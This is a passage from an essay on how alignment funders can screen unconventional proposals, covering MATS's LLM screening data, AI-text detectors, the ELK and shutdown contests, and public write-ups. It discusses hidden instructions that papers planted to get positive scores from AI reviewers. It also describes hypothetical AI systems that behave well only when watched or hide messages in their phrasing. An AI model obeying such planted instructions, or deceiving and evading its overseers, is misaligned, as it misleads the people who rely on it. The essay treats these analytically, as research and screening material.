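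The applicants who advanced despite failing the composite screen are more informative. Excluding those added for Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs a separate selection process, MATS added 118 people to the final stage because the model had recommended them for particular streams. Streams ranked 13 of them, or 11%, compared with 19% of the whole final-stage pool. The model's recommendations therefore selected less well than the usual route, but they advanced 13 people whom a mentor wanted and the composite alone would have rejected. The composite also rejected 14 of Nanda's own trainees, 8 of whom were eventually ranked, mostly through his process.

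If streams would also have ranked 11% of the 892, the gate would have lost 98 people, compared with the 147 whom streams did rank. The true share is probably lower, since the model had flagged the 118 as promising, but even at 3% the gate would have lost 27. Only an audit of a random sample of the rejected applicants would show the true number.

### How useful the model's recommendations were

The model gave each applicant one of four labels for each stream, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares these labels with the streams' decisions for 9,143 applicant-stream pairs in the final stage. The streams ranked the applicant in 257 of these pairs, and the model had recommended advancing 251 of them, a sensitivity of 98%.

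The model recommended nearly all the people that streams ranked, but mostly because it recommended nearly everyone. It said "advance" for 91% of applicant-stream pairs, and streams ranked only 3.0% of those, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. Some of that low precision was unavoidable because each stream ranks only a handful of people. The labels were somewhat informative, since streams ranked 5.9% of the "strong advance" pairs, 2.1% of the "lean advance" pairs and 0.7% of the rejects. Together, the four labels give an AUC of about 0.64. If streams had read only the "strong advance" applications, they would have avoided 77% of the reading but missed just over half of the people they ranked. Streams could see the labels before ranking anyone, which may have made the model look better than it was.

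Abram Demski, who is known for mathematical work on agent foundations, had what was probably the stream closest to unconventional theory. The model recommended 49 of the stream's 60 applicants, including all 13 who made the stream's ranking. Rejecting 11 applicants at random would have spared all 13 only about one time in twenty. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small stream whose applicants had already passed two stages. In another stream of the same round, mentors ranked 3 of the 11 applicants the model had rejected, a higher share than among those it had recommended.

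Being chosen by a stream doesn't prove ability either. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and an independently designed engineering test, although the 87 people who took the test had all passed severe selection. MATS also compared model and human grading against mentors' later ratings of 145 fellows from two earlier cohorts. A model's simple count of each applicant's skills explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17%. But the human reviewers had scored broader qualities, and the count was a stripped-down version of the 2026 rubric, so the two methods have not yet been compared fairly.

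MIT Solve, which runs open calls for technology-based social projects, reports a better experience with AI screening. *Did AI Get It Right?* describes strong agreement between AI and human judgement in the first year. Reviewers judged 63% of the model's explanations for rejecting an application clear and accurate enough to share with the applicant. This evidence comes from a different setting, though, and checking whether a project fits a published challenge is much easier than deciding whether a new theory of alignment is sound.

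### What generated text does to written applications

Applicants have language models too, so funders can learn less from good writing than they used to. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects by submitting an asking price and a short proposal similar to a cover letter. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

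Before language models were common, a more tailored proposal on an online job platform signalled that the worker had put in more effort and was more likely to complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

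Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how workers and employers behave. The changes are large partly because employers had little other information about ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of its variation.

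This evidence also comes from another setting, but the engineer is in a similar position. He could once have shown some seriousness by writing forty careful pages, but now anyone can generate forty careful-looking pages in an afternoon. Unlike a cover letter, which is useful mainly as a sign of something else, his manuscript has value in its content, because a proof is right or wrong whoever or whatever wrote it. Funders can still learn from that content, but they have to check it, which takes the most effort.

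Generated text can also increase the number of applications. In response, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from any one lead researcher since 25 September 2025, after some had submitted more than forty in a single round. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. A per-person limit wouldn't help a small fund that gets one generated proposal each from a thousand people.

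MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from between 878 and 1,454 in each of the previous four cohorts. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, MATS (2026) said it had shortened the form so that most people could finish in one to two hours. The growth therefore shouldn't all be attributed to chatbots.

### Detecting generated text

MATS ran its applications through Pangram, the AI-text detector that Habryka's platform also uses. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). On the question that most people answered, which asked them to explain their ranking of AI risks, streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer it classified as human.

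This is a weak filter. The AUC was 0.57, so under the normal model, a cut-off that passes 20% of weak applications would pass only about 28% of good ones. MATS also couldn't tell whether reviewers marked down text that seemed AI-generated or whether the people who submitted it were weaker applicants.

Detectors' error rates vary widely. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven early detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as machine-written. Newer tools are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared several detectors on human and generated passages and found that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both near zero.

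Even a low error rate adds up when a program checks several answers and acts on the worst result. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human answers and an applicant writes five, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5%. Among 1,000 applicants who wrote everything themselves, about fifty would be flagged. MATS warns that people who only used a chatbot to correct their English may also get flagged.

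For unconventional proposals, a correct flag isn't very informative either. The engineer may have done all the thinking himself and used a chatbot to tidy his prose, or he may have typed every word of a theory that a chatbot talked him into. A fund could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to ask how he developed the theory, but not to reject it.

### Whether a model can judge a new theory

Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on unconventional alignment theory. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of machine learning papers. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews by language models with reviews by people and found that the models focused on technical validity and paid much less attention to novelty when they criticised a paper. A funder reading such a review could easily mistake a missing comment on novelty for a verdict that the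 idea was new. To find out whether the engineer's "closure" is new, the fund would have to ask the model directly and then check the works it names.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model reviewers on machine learning papers that an AI system had written with fabricated results and polished presentation. The reviewers often accepted these papers, and sometimes they noted signs of misconduct but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. This suggests that a fund should read the model's list of weaknesses and ignore its overall score, at least until the fund has tested how the two relate. Newer models may review better, but applicants can also use them to write more convincing applications.

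In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews, hidden in white or tiny type. A fund can remove hidden text by converting each page to an image and extracting only the text that a person could see. Ordinary persuasion is harder to remove. An applicant can show drafts to the same model that the fund uses, ask what would raise the score, and revise until the score is high. After fifty rounds, the score mostly reflects how long the applicant kept revising. An applicant may do this without intending to cheat, since people are often advised to ask a chatbot for criticism and act on it.

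A fund can limit the damage by giving the model narrower tasks than judging merit. It could ask the model to translate the engineer's eleven terms into standard vocabulary, summarize in one paragraph what each theorem claims, and list the page where each assumption enters. A person can check those answers against the manuscript much faster than they could produce them, and the engineer can correct a bad translation. He has little to gain from tuning his prose to the model, because the fund isn't asking it for a score.

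The fund can also test the model before relying on it. It could insert a false step or a circular assumption into half of a set of sound but unfamiliar theoretical papers, then count how often the model finds the error and how often it reports one that isn't there. The papers should be unpublished or very recent, since a model may have seen older ones in training and recognise them as respected work. At 15 cents a reading, a hundred trials would cost $15, but a qualified person would need days to plant errors subtle enough for a fair test.

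## Asking applicants to answer a known objection

If the engineer's theory has a fatal flaw, a reviewer might need ten hours to find it. It is much quicker to pick a known objection that defeated similar proposals and ask him how his theory deals with it. He knows his forty pages better than anyone, so he can answer in one page, and the reviewer judges that page instead of the manuscript. Hard work alone isn't enough to pass, because he could spend forty hours on his answer and still get it wrong.

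### The procedure

1. A staff member works out what the proposal relies on, such as tests of behaviour or a new training method, and picks a published objection to proposals of that kind.
2. The fund sends the objection in a few plain sentences, with a link to its source, and asks for an answer of up to 500 words within two weeks. It tells the applicant that he may argue that the objection rests on a false premise.
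3. A reader who understands the objection checks whether the applicant restated it correctly, whether the answer engages it, and whether he said what would make the plan fail.
4. If the answer is unclear or nearly good enough, the fund asks one follow-up question. Otherwise it sends the proposal to full review or declines it.

Restating the objection matters because people often answer an easier one. An answer engages the objection if it identifies the specific step in the plan that blocks it or a specific false premise in it. The failure condition shows the reviewer where to look next, and an applicant who can't think of one probably hasn't looked for problems. A good answer doesn't show that the plan works, so it should lead to a full review rather than a grant.

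### One objection and three answers

Suppose the engineer's manuscript defines a closed system as one where anything that affects the system's actions must also appear in its reports to its operators. He wants to certify AI systems as closed before anyone uses them, but he is vague about how. The fund describes a system that can tell tests from real use and behaves well only while people are observing it, because failing a test would get it retrained. The fund then asks how his plan would detect such a system or stop one from developing.

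In a strong answer, he starts by conceding that no record of good behaviour can prove a system honest, because a patient dishonest system would produce the same record. So instead of certifying closure by testing, he would build the system in two parts. One part would write a report, and the part that acts would receive only the text of that report. A plan that isn't in the report then can't reach the part that acts, whether or not anyone is watching. He adds that the reporting part might hide instructions in its choice of words, and that his second theorem assumes it doesn't. He proposes to start by training a small system of this kind and checking its reports for hidden messages. If there were any, his approach would fail.

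This may still be wrong, because the acting part could form plans of its own. But the reviewer now knows which assumptions to examine, and might be able to decide without reading all forty pages.

In a weak answer, the applicant writes that a system might misbehave when nobody is looking, so he would watch it constantly, add surprise tests, and certify it after 10,000 clean results. He has tried to answer the objection, but he ignores the part about the system being able to tell tests from real use. A capable system might recognise a real opportunity, such as control of its own training code, because no tester would dare to offer one. He also doesn't name any result that would count against his plan. The fund could ask how he would test for behaviour that appears only when the opportunity is real, and decline the application if he just proposes more tests.

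In an evasive answer, he writes that the objection belongs to an outdated view that separates the observer from the system. He says that in closure theory the two form a single recursive whole, so the idea of unobserved behaviour is meaningless, and he refers to sections 3 to 5 for the explanation. This looks like an attack on a premise, but it would sound just as plausible if "closure" meant something else, and it gives no reason why a program in a data centre couldn't act differently while its operators were asleep.

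Suppose the applicant had instead proposed using an AI only to write mathematical proofs, which a simple independent program then checks. He could actually attack the objection's premise that the operators have to trust the system's intentions, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. That answer should pass, although he would still have to explain how people make sure they are proving the right statement and how they keep the system from acting in any other way.

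### Where to find objections

The best-known collection of objections is *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, numbered some forty reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and called the result a poorly organised list of rants. Many points depend on contested forecasts, and some are about politics rather than any particular design, so a fund can't send applicants the list as it is. But several points work well as questions once rewritten in neutral language.

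*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) is more useful as a guide to reading the answers. Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, imagined asking other researchers whether their plans would survive a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly start to apply far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. He thought most of the plans assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it, and very few attacked it. He also separated answers that solve a problem from answers that deny it exists, and said he would be interested to hear the case for denial. Soares warned that he was probably misrepresenting the people he discussed, which is a good reason to let applicants reply.

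The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, has published the most precise objections. Its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) describes training methods that might make an AI answer questions honestly, and gives a specific hypothetical case in which each would fail.

A fund could turn these sources into a short reference sheet:

| What the proposal relies on | Objection to send | Source |
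|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests | A capable system can choose its visible behaviour to mislead the testers | *AGI Ruin*, point 31 |
| Experiments on weaker systems | Some problems, including deliberate deception, may first appear in more capable ones | *AGI Ruin*, point 13 |
| A carefully chosen training objective | A system trained on an objective may not pursue it in new situations | *AGI Ruin*, point 16 |
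| Training against a detector of bad thoughts | The training also favours bad thoughts that the detector misses | *AGI Ruin*, point 27 |
| Asking the AI what is true | It may learn to say what a person would believe | ARC's ELK report |

### The ELK prize

The closest thing to a real trial of this filter was a contest ARC ran in January and February 2022. The contest used an imaginary vault in which an AI guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. ARC wanted to train another part, the reporter, to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there, even if someone has tampered with the camera.

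People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer themselves, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred about the vault, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people most need the truth. An entrant had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator. ARC then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation where the method would produce the human simulator instead.

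In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) required applicants to answer known objections. To win $5,000, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had already published, or argue that the assumptions behind some of them were impossible or inconsistent. It didn't have to solve the problem. A proposal could earn $50,000 if it was new to ARC and seemed especially promising, or if ARC needed a new idea to break it. When several people sent similar ideas, ARC could post a counterexample in the comments, which later entrants also had to address.

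One line of proposals shows how this worked:

1. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or the camera is faking it. ARC replied that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these proposals got honourable mentions of $1,000.
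2. Others suggested rewarding a reporter only if its answers help a second AI with some task, which random stories wouldn't do. ARC replied that a reporter could hide useful information in its phrasing. It considered that loophole almost always available, so proposals with no defence against it also got $1,000.
3. The better versions removed information from the phrasing and checked the answers for consistency. To break them, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide information in claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. That was a substantial new assumption, so these proposals won full prizes.

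The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, submitted before 14 January, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* lists final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, with $274,000 awarded altogether. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the $50,000.

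The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but they were more similar than it had expected, and most explored approaches it had already considered. Fewer than twenty families covered about 90% of the entries, so a short list of objections might cover most of the proposals a small fund gets. But ARC had given everyone the same problem and examples. Unconventional proposals to an open call are probably more varied, and the ones a fund most wants to find may be among the few that fit no family.

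ARC said that it made many fuzzy judgment calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and didn't plan to correct its mistakes. It wasn't sure whether one group of proposals deserved prizes, because the counterexample to them had the same structure as a published one but wasn't technically the same. A fund will have the same problem whenever an applicant answers the exact wording of an objection but not the idea behind it. ARC also warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent signal about a proposal's value, since many interesting ideas didn't meet the condition.

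The winners didn't have working solutions either. ARC described a counterexample, sometimes tentative, to every prizewinning approach. The contest seems to have been better at finding people who could think about the problem than at finding solutions. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed mainly to find people ARC might hire. He also expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

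Outsiders could apparently pass this kind of screen. One award recipient in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* had been on the site for about a month. Another entrant, who had almost no formal technical education, wrote proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible. He spent 20 to 30 hours on them, though he had also talked with ARC's founder about AI for years. Several other winners, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski, already worked in the field. ARC didn't report how often newcomers won compared with established researchers.

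A small fund could reply to rough outlines as ARC planned to, with brief standard answers, such as that a proposal qualified, that it might qualify if it addressed a particular issue, or that ARC couldn't easily understand it. The last answer is useful to an applicant with a private vocabulary, because he learns that his first problem is the writing.

### The AI Alignment Awards

In a second contest, even closer to the one-page answer, AI Alignment Awards invited newcomers to write up to 500 words on one of two problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, where an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, or how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off. Anyone who proposed a solution to the shutdown problem had to explain how it dealt with the core challenges in an earlier paper, and how it might fail.

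An early version of the shutdown contest's rules gave 25% of the marks for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it and 25% for explaining the proposal's limitations. A fund would make almost the same three checks. The organisers later said they had posted an outdated document by mistake, so the judges may not have used those weights. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000.

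The contests drew 118 submissions. In July 2023, AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, well below the advertised maximum of $100,000, along with several honourable mentions of $1,000. The announcement includes the judges' comments on each winner but no scores for the losing entries or lessons about the format.

The comments suggest that the judges sometimes rewarded understanding more than the plan. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The proposal won $11,000. Ruthenis had also won an ELK prize, which hints that the two contests measured a similar ability, though one person isn't enough to establish that.

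Elliott Thornley won the largest prize by rejecting a premise. Earlier theorems had suggested that the shutdown problem is hard for any agent that maximises expected utility, which means ranking options by their average payoff. Thornley proved that the difficulty remains under weaker assumptions, then went through them to see which one a designer could drop. He chose completeness, which rules out gaps where an agent has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them gets slightly better. He proposed training agents to have such gaps between outcomes in which people press the shutdown button at different times. He also listed weaknesses in the proposal, including that the training method was speculative.

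Another winner, Maximilian Snyder, produced a new objection that a fund can use. He considered two rules that seem sensible for an agent that doesn't care whether people shut it down:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, prefer the one with the higher average payoff.
- If one action pays more than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, prefer that action.

Snyder proved that no agent can always follow both without preferring things in a circle. An invented example with four actions is enough to see why:

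| Action | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D, and the second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Soares, who was also a judge, suggested using the result to analyse other proposals by asking which of the two rules each one drops, and why. An applicant with a new shutdown design can answer that in a paragraph, and a reader can check the arithmetic in a few minutes.

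### Barriers in mathematics

Mathematicians have screened ambitious claims from strangers in a similar way for decades. The most famous open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, or roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. A $1 million prize attracts many attempts, and specialists don't have time to find the mistake in each one.

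Complexity theorists have several theorems, called barriers, which show that whole families of arguments can't settle whether P equals NP. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay imagined letting every program call the same subroutine, which answers certain questions instantly. P equals NP with some of these subroutines but not with others, so an argument that would work equally well with any subroutine can't settle the question. In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich showed that another common style of argument, if it worked, would also break kinds of cryptography that most experts believe are secure. Aaronson and Wigderson added a third barrier in 2008, which extends the first to newer algebraic methods. A specialist can ask how a new proof gets past these barriers, and stop reading if its author has never heard of them.

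Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist behind the third barrier, has also published two lists of informal signs that a claimed proof is wrong. One of the ten signs on his 2008 list is that the proof conflicts with a known impossibility result the authors never mention. His 2010 list covers only claims that P ≠ NP, and its first sign is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for similar problems that are known to be easy.

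That test had just been useful. Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP, had circulated a proof of about a hundred pages, and mathematicians who read it together online found serious problems within about a week. One was that his argument about a hard type of logic puzzle seemed to apply equally to a similar puzzle that computers solve quickly, which would mean it proved something false.

The same test works on the engineer's theorem. A fund could describe a ten-line program that answers questions honestly until a certain date and lies afterwards, and ask him whether it is closed by his definition. If it is, the theorem is false. If it isn't, he should be able to say which clause of the definition it violates, and the fund can then ask how he would detect the same violation in a system with billions of parameters.

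The comparison with mathematics is limited because the barriers there are theorems that every specialist accepts, while most objections in alignment are arguments with disputed premises. Snyder's result is an exception, but it covers a single problem. Aaronson's lists also include signs about presentation, such as not using standard mathematical typesetting. That would count against a self-taught outsider, and a chatbot could fix it in seconds.

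### When the objection has the wrong premise

Any objection a fund chooses will depend on a theory of what makes alignment hard. The objection that a system might behave well only while observed depends on the assumption that an AI could have stable aims and conceal them. An applicant proposing a different kind of system may reasonably reject that assumption. Similarly, Soares's question about a sudden jump in ability has little relevance for an applicant who expects gradual progress.

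In a comment on the AI Alignment Awards announcement, a researcher who had worked on shutdown for years said that two of the judges believed alignment needs an entire scientific revolution. He called this a minority view and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He thought published papers with mathematical proofs had already mostly solved the technical side of the problem, and that the hard part was getting companies to use the solutions. He might well have failed a screen that required him to accept the contest's premise, even though he knew the literature better than most entrants.

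ARC's rules and Thornley's prize both suggest a way to handle this. Applicants may reject a premise if they name it, give a reason to think it is false, and explain how their plan works without it. Calling the objection outdated isn't enough. If the first reader finds an applicant's reason for rejecting a premise unconvincing, a second reader with different views should check it, because a reader's own commitments are most likely to decide the outcome in these cases. The objection can also be wrong. The newcomer who had just won an ELK award argued in the comments against one of ARC's counterexamples.

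Some good proposals also don't claim to solve anything. A new way of describing an AI's goals might be valuable even if it has nothing to do with deception, and asking its author how it stops deception would only produce a forced answer. In that case the fund should choose another objection or skip this step. The fund should also allow for unfamiliar vocabulary. Wentworth had to translate one winning entry into standard technical language before he could say what was new in it, and a less patient reader might have concluded that its author hadn't understood the problem.

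### Answers from a chatbot

ARC ran its contest before ChatGPT existed. Applicants can now paste the fund's email into a language model and, within seconds, get a reply that restates point 31, proposes a defence and adds a paragraph on how the plan might fail. Yudkowsky's list and the usual replies to it have been public for years, so a current model has very probably been trained on them. Since the fund has told applicants what it will look for, a fluent stock reply may pass all three checks.

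One remedy is to write a fresh objection from the manuscript itself, such as the program that lies after a certain date. The applicant can still use a chatbot, but the answer has to agree with his own definitions, and a reader can check whether it does. If he finds a correct answer with the chatbot's help, the fund has still learned something about the theory. But writing the objection requires a better-qualified person, who has to understand the definition of closure well enough to build a case against it, and it might take an hour instead of fifteen minutes.

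The other remedy is a fifteen-minute call about the written answer. The reader changes one detail, such as letting the part of the system that acts remember past reports, and asks how that affects the theorem. Someone who built the theory can usually say which step might fail, while someone who has been passing on a chatbot's text will probably struggle unless he is also using a chatbot during the call. But a live conversation also penalises applicants who are nervous, think slowly or are speaking a second language. The fund can reduce that by holding the conversation in text and letting applicants send a better answer the next day.

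For an unconventional theory, the fresh objection seems better because it tests the idea and doesn't depend on how the applicant performs under pressure. A call is worth adding when the grant would pay the applicant to develop the theory, since the fund then needs to know how well he understands it. Both recommendations rest on reasoning rather than evidence.

### Cost and accuracy

No study appears to have measured how accurately this filter separates good proposals from weak ones. Neither contest followed up on the losing entries or compared its decisions with independent reviews.

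The time savings are easier to estimate. In the invented round of 200 applications, 43 passed the first filter, and 4 of those were worthwhile. If choosing an objection and reading the answer takes half an hour, the fund spends about 22 hours on all 43. A full review takes eight hours, so this step saves time overall if it stops at least three applications. If it stopped half of the 39 weak ones, it would save a net 135 hours or so. The applicants would spend perhaps 170 hours in total, at four hours each, although someone who had to learn the background first could easily need twenty.

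The filter could reject worthwhile applications, and losing just one of the 4 would mean losing a quarter of what the fund was looking for. To measure how often this happens, the fund could collect and score the answers for several rounds, hide the scores from its reviewers, and fully review all 43 applications anyway. If all 4 worthwhile applicants in a round gave passing answers, the fund could be 95% confident only that the filter's sensitivity was above 47%. To be equally confident that it was above 90%, the fund would need to see 29 worthwhile applicants all pass, which would take about seven rounds.

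## Requiring a public write-up and reading the response

When the fund raises an objection, it tests the engineer's theory against one difficulty, and someone at the fund has to know enough to choose that difficulty. If he publishes the theory where alignment researchers will see it, they can choose the difficulties, and one of them may spot a flaw that nobody at the fund would have thought of. The fund then reads the discussion, which might take half an hour. But this depends on strangers volunteering to read a newcomer's theory, and they often don't.

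### What the fund asks for

The applicant writes a self-contained post of perhaps 1,500 words that states his claim, his argument for it and the point where the argument is most likely to fail. He defines any coined term he can't avoid and links to the full manuscript. If he has already answered an objection for the fund, he can include the answer.

Before he writes the post, the fund should ask for a three-sentence summary. The idea comes from LessWrong, where a moderator advised newcomers in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023) to make their audience and main point clear in about three sentences. The engineer might write:

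> This post is for people who design ways to oversee AI systems. I call a system closed if everything that affects its actions also appears in its reports. I argue that a two-part system is closed if the part that acts sees only a text report from the other part. This assumes that the reporting part can't hide instructions in its choice of words, which I haven't shown.

A staff member can tell in a minute whether this makes sense. If the engineer had written that closure theory unites control engineering with ethics and has profound implications, the staff member would have nothing to check. The fund could then ask him to try again before he spends twenty hours on a post that nobody will finish reading.

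He could publish on LessWrong, which probably has the most readers who know alignment theory, or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that shares its posts with LessWrong. The EA Forum has a broader audience that is more interested in where money should go than in the details of a proof. He could also post a public funding proposal on Manifund, where potential donors can question him about the budget as well as the idea.

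After about three weeks, he sends the fund a link and a short note on what he changed because of the comments.

### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it appears. Their standard reasons for rejection, some of which appear in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), include beginner-level AI content, failure to address earlier discussion, an introduction that doesn't explain the post's purpose, and muddled reasoning. Muddled reasoning covers strange premises without justification and "use of weird categories". Anyone can browse the rejected submissions, which usually include the reason for rejection.

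*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compared a first post to an admissions essay and listed long manifestos among the likely rejects, so the engineer's full manuscript would probably be rejected. The moderator advised newcomers to build credibility with shorter posts before asking anyone to evaluate a treatise. Posts about AI face a higher bar because there are so many of them. For people whose first attempt fell short, the moderator recommended about 16 hours of background reading and 4 hours of work on one narrow question, and was happy to lose anyone with confused views who wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

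The Alignment Forum is harder to join. It accepted very few new members and suggested that applicants post on LessWrong instead, according to application text that a moderator quoted in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The moderators didn't answer applications, but considered them when they next sent out invitations. Members and moderators could promote a good LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, and a moderator offered to tell authors who asked whether their post would be promoted, within a day of asking. The engineer should therefore start on LessWrong, and the fund shouldn't make Alignment Forum membership a condition.

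According to *Forum update* (2020), the EA Forum also screened newcomers in 2020 by hiding each new user's posts until a moderator had reviewed the user.

### The 2026 rules on generated text

Both forums changed their rules on machine-written text in 2026, and LessWrong's remain stricter. Under its earlier rule, authors had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators called this a de facto ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users but not on established ones. The policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) allows machine-written text, but authors must put anything a language model wrote or substantially revised into a labelled block that names the model, even if a person edited the text afterwards. Authors may use a model for research or light editing without a label. Enforcement has become stricter, though, because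 software now rejects posts from both new and established authors if their unlabelled text scores above a threshold on a detector. The moderators planned to lower that threshold. They also warned that a newcomer's post is unlikely to get through if most of it is in labelled blocks.

The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If someone asks why an author is so confident about a claim, the answer shouldn't be that a chatbot wrote the sentence and the author doesn't quite believe it. A fund wants this too, so that it can see how applicants defend their own claims.

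Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of help alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it in his style and edits the result. He thought labelling several of his popular posts as machine-written would have been destructive. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and none of them would have triggered the detector. Habryka, who helps run the site, added that he basically didn't trust people to judge whether they really stood behind text a model had helped write. Another moderator said experienced users also misjudged this, though less often than new ones.

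The EA Forum labels AI-written posts and lets readers decide whether to read them. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. Since 3 July 2026, it has run posts through Pangram and automatically labelled those above a certain score as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label on a saved draft and dispute it with the moderators.

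A fund that requires a public post should warn applicants about these rules and tell them that rough English is acceptable. Otherwise the engineer may ask a chatbot to polish his post, and software may reject it before anyone has considered closure.

### Why moderators reject so much, and whom they lose

In spring 2023, LessWrong's moderators were rejecting around nine comments a day from new users, while only two or three met their standard. They considered publishing everything and letting users vote, but decided that too many people would waste time on bad posts. They also said they couldn't give every newcomer individual feedback.

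The volume seems to have grown since then. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 guide for people who have developed a theory with a chatbot, describes scientists as "flooded with an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs". In 2026, a daily reader of the EA Forum complained that perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, apparently machine-written and mostly by brand-new users, made it hard to find the newcomers he wanted to read. SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers, turned away most submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was partly to relieve its moderators.

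The 2025 guide's warning signs include coined terminology, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, and words like "recursive" and "coherence". The engineer has eleven coined terms and no publications on AI. Even if his theory were sound, a moderator with a long queue could easily mistake it for another product of a flattering chatbot.

Critics have described capable people whom these filters kept out. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a PhD student working on how to interpret machine learning models who applied to the forum twice in 2020 and never heard back. He eventually published there through a co-author's account. A moderator replied that the student's record didn't yet meet the bar, but admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot about his kind of research. The moderators suggested posting on LessWrong, but the student worried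 that other researchers would dislike having to enter an AI safety forum through a site about rationality.

People with fewer connections may get even less of a response. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away wrote that posting on a personal blog wouldn't help, because the aim was to get feedback. Another user said that LessWrong had rejected his post for relying on a language model when he hadn't used one. The moderators acknowledge that they can be wrong and that they often disagree with each other, which is partly why they publish the rejections.

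Funders should read the reason for a rejection and ignore the rejection itself. If a moderator wrote that the post ignores a well-known argument, the fund can ask the applicant about that argument, but if a detector stopped the post, the fund learns almost nothing about the theory. In either case, the applicant should be able to publish the write-up on their own page and invite comments there, although fewer people will see it.

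### Reading the comments before the votes

A funder should look for a comment that identifies a particular step in the argument, then see what the author did about it. Suppose a researcher comments on the engineer's post that the part of the engineer's system that acts could form its own plan. That plan would affect the system's actions without appearing in any report, so the system wouldn't be closed.

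In a good reply, the engineer admits he overlooked this. He adds the condition that the acting part must be a program small enough for people to inspect, and concedes that this condition limits what the system can do. The change makes his theorem narrower, but it may now be true. In a bad reply, he writes that the commenter hasn't understood closure and should read sections 3 to 5. In a third reply, he thanks the commenter warmly and posts 2,000 words that restate the theory without mentioning the acting part.

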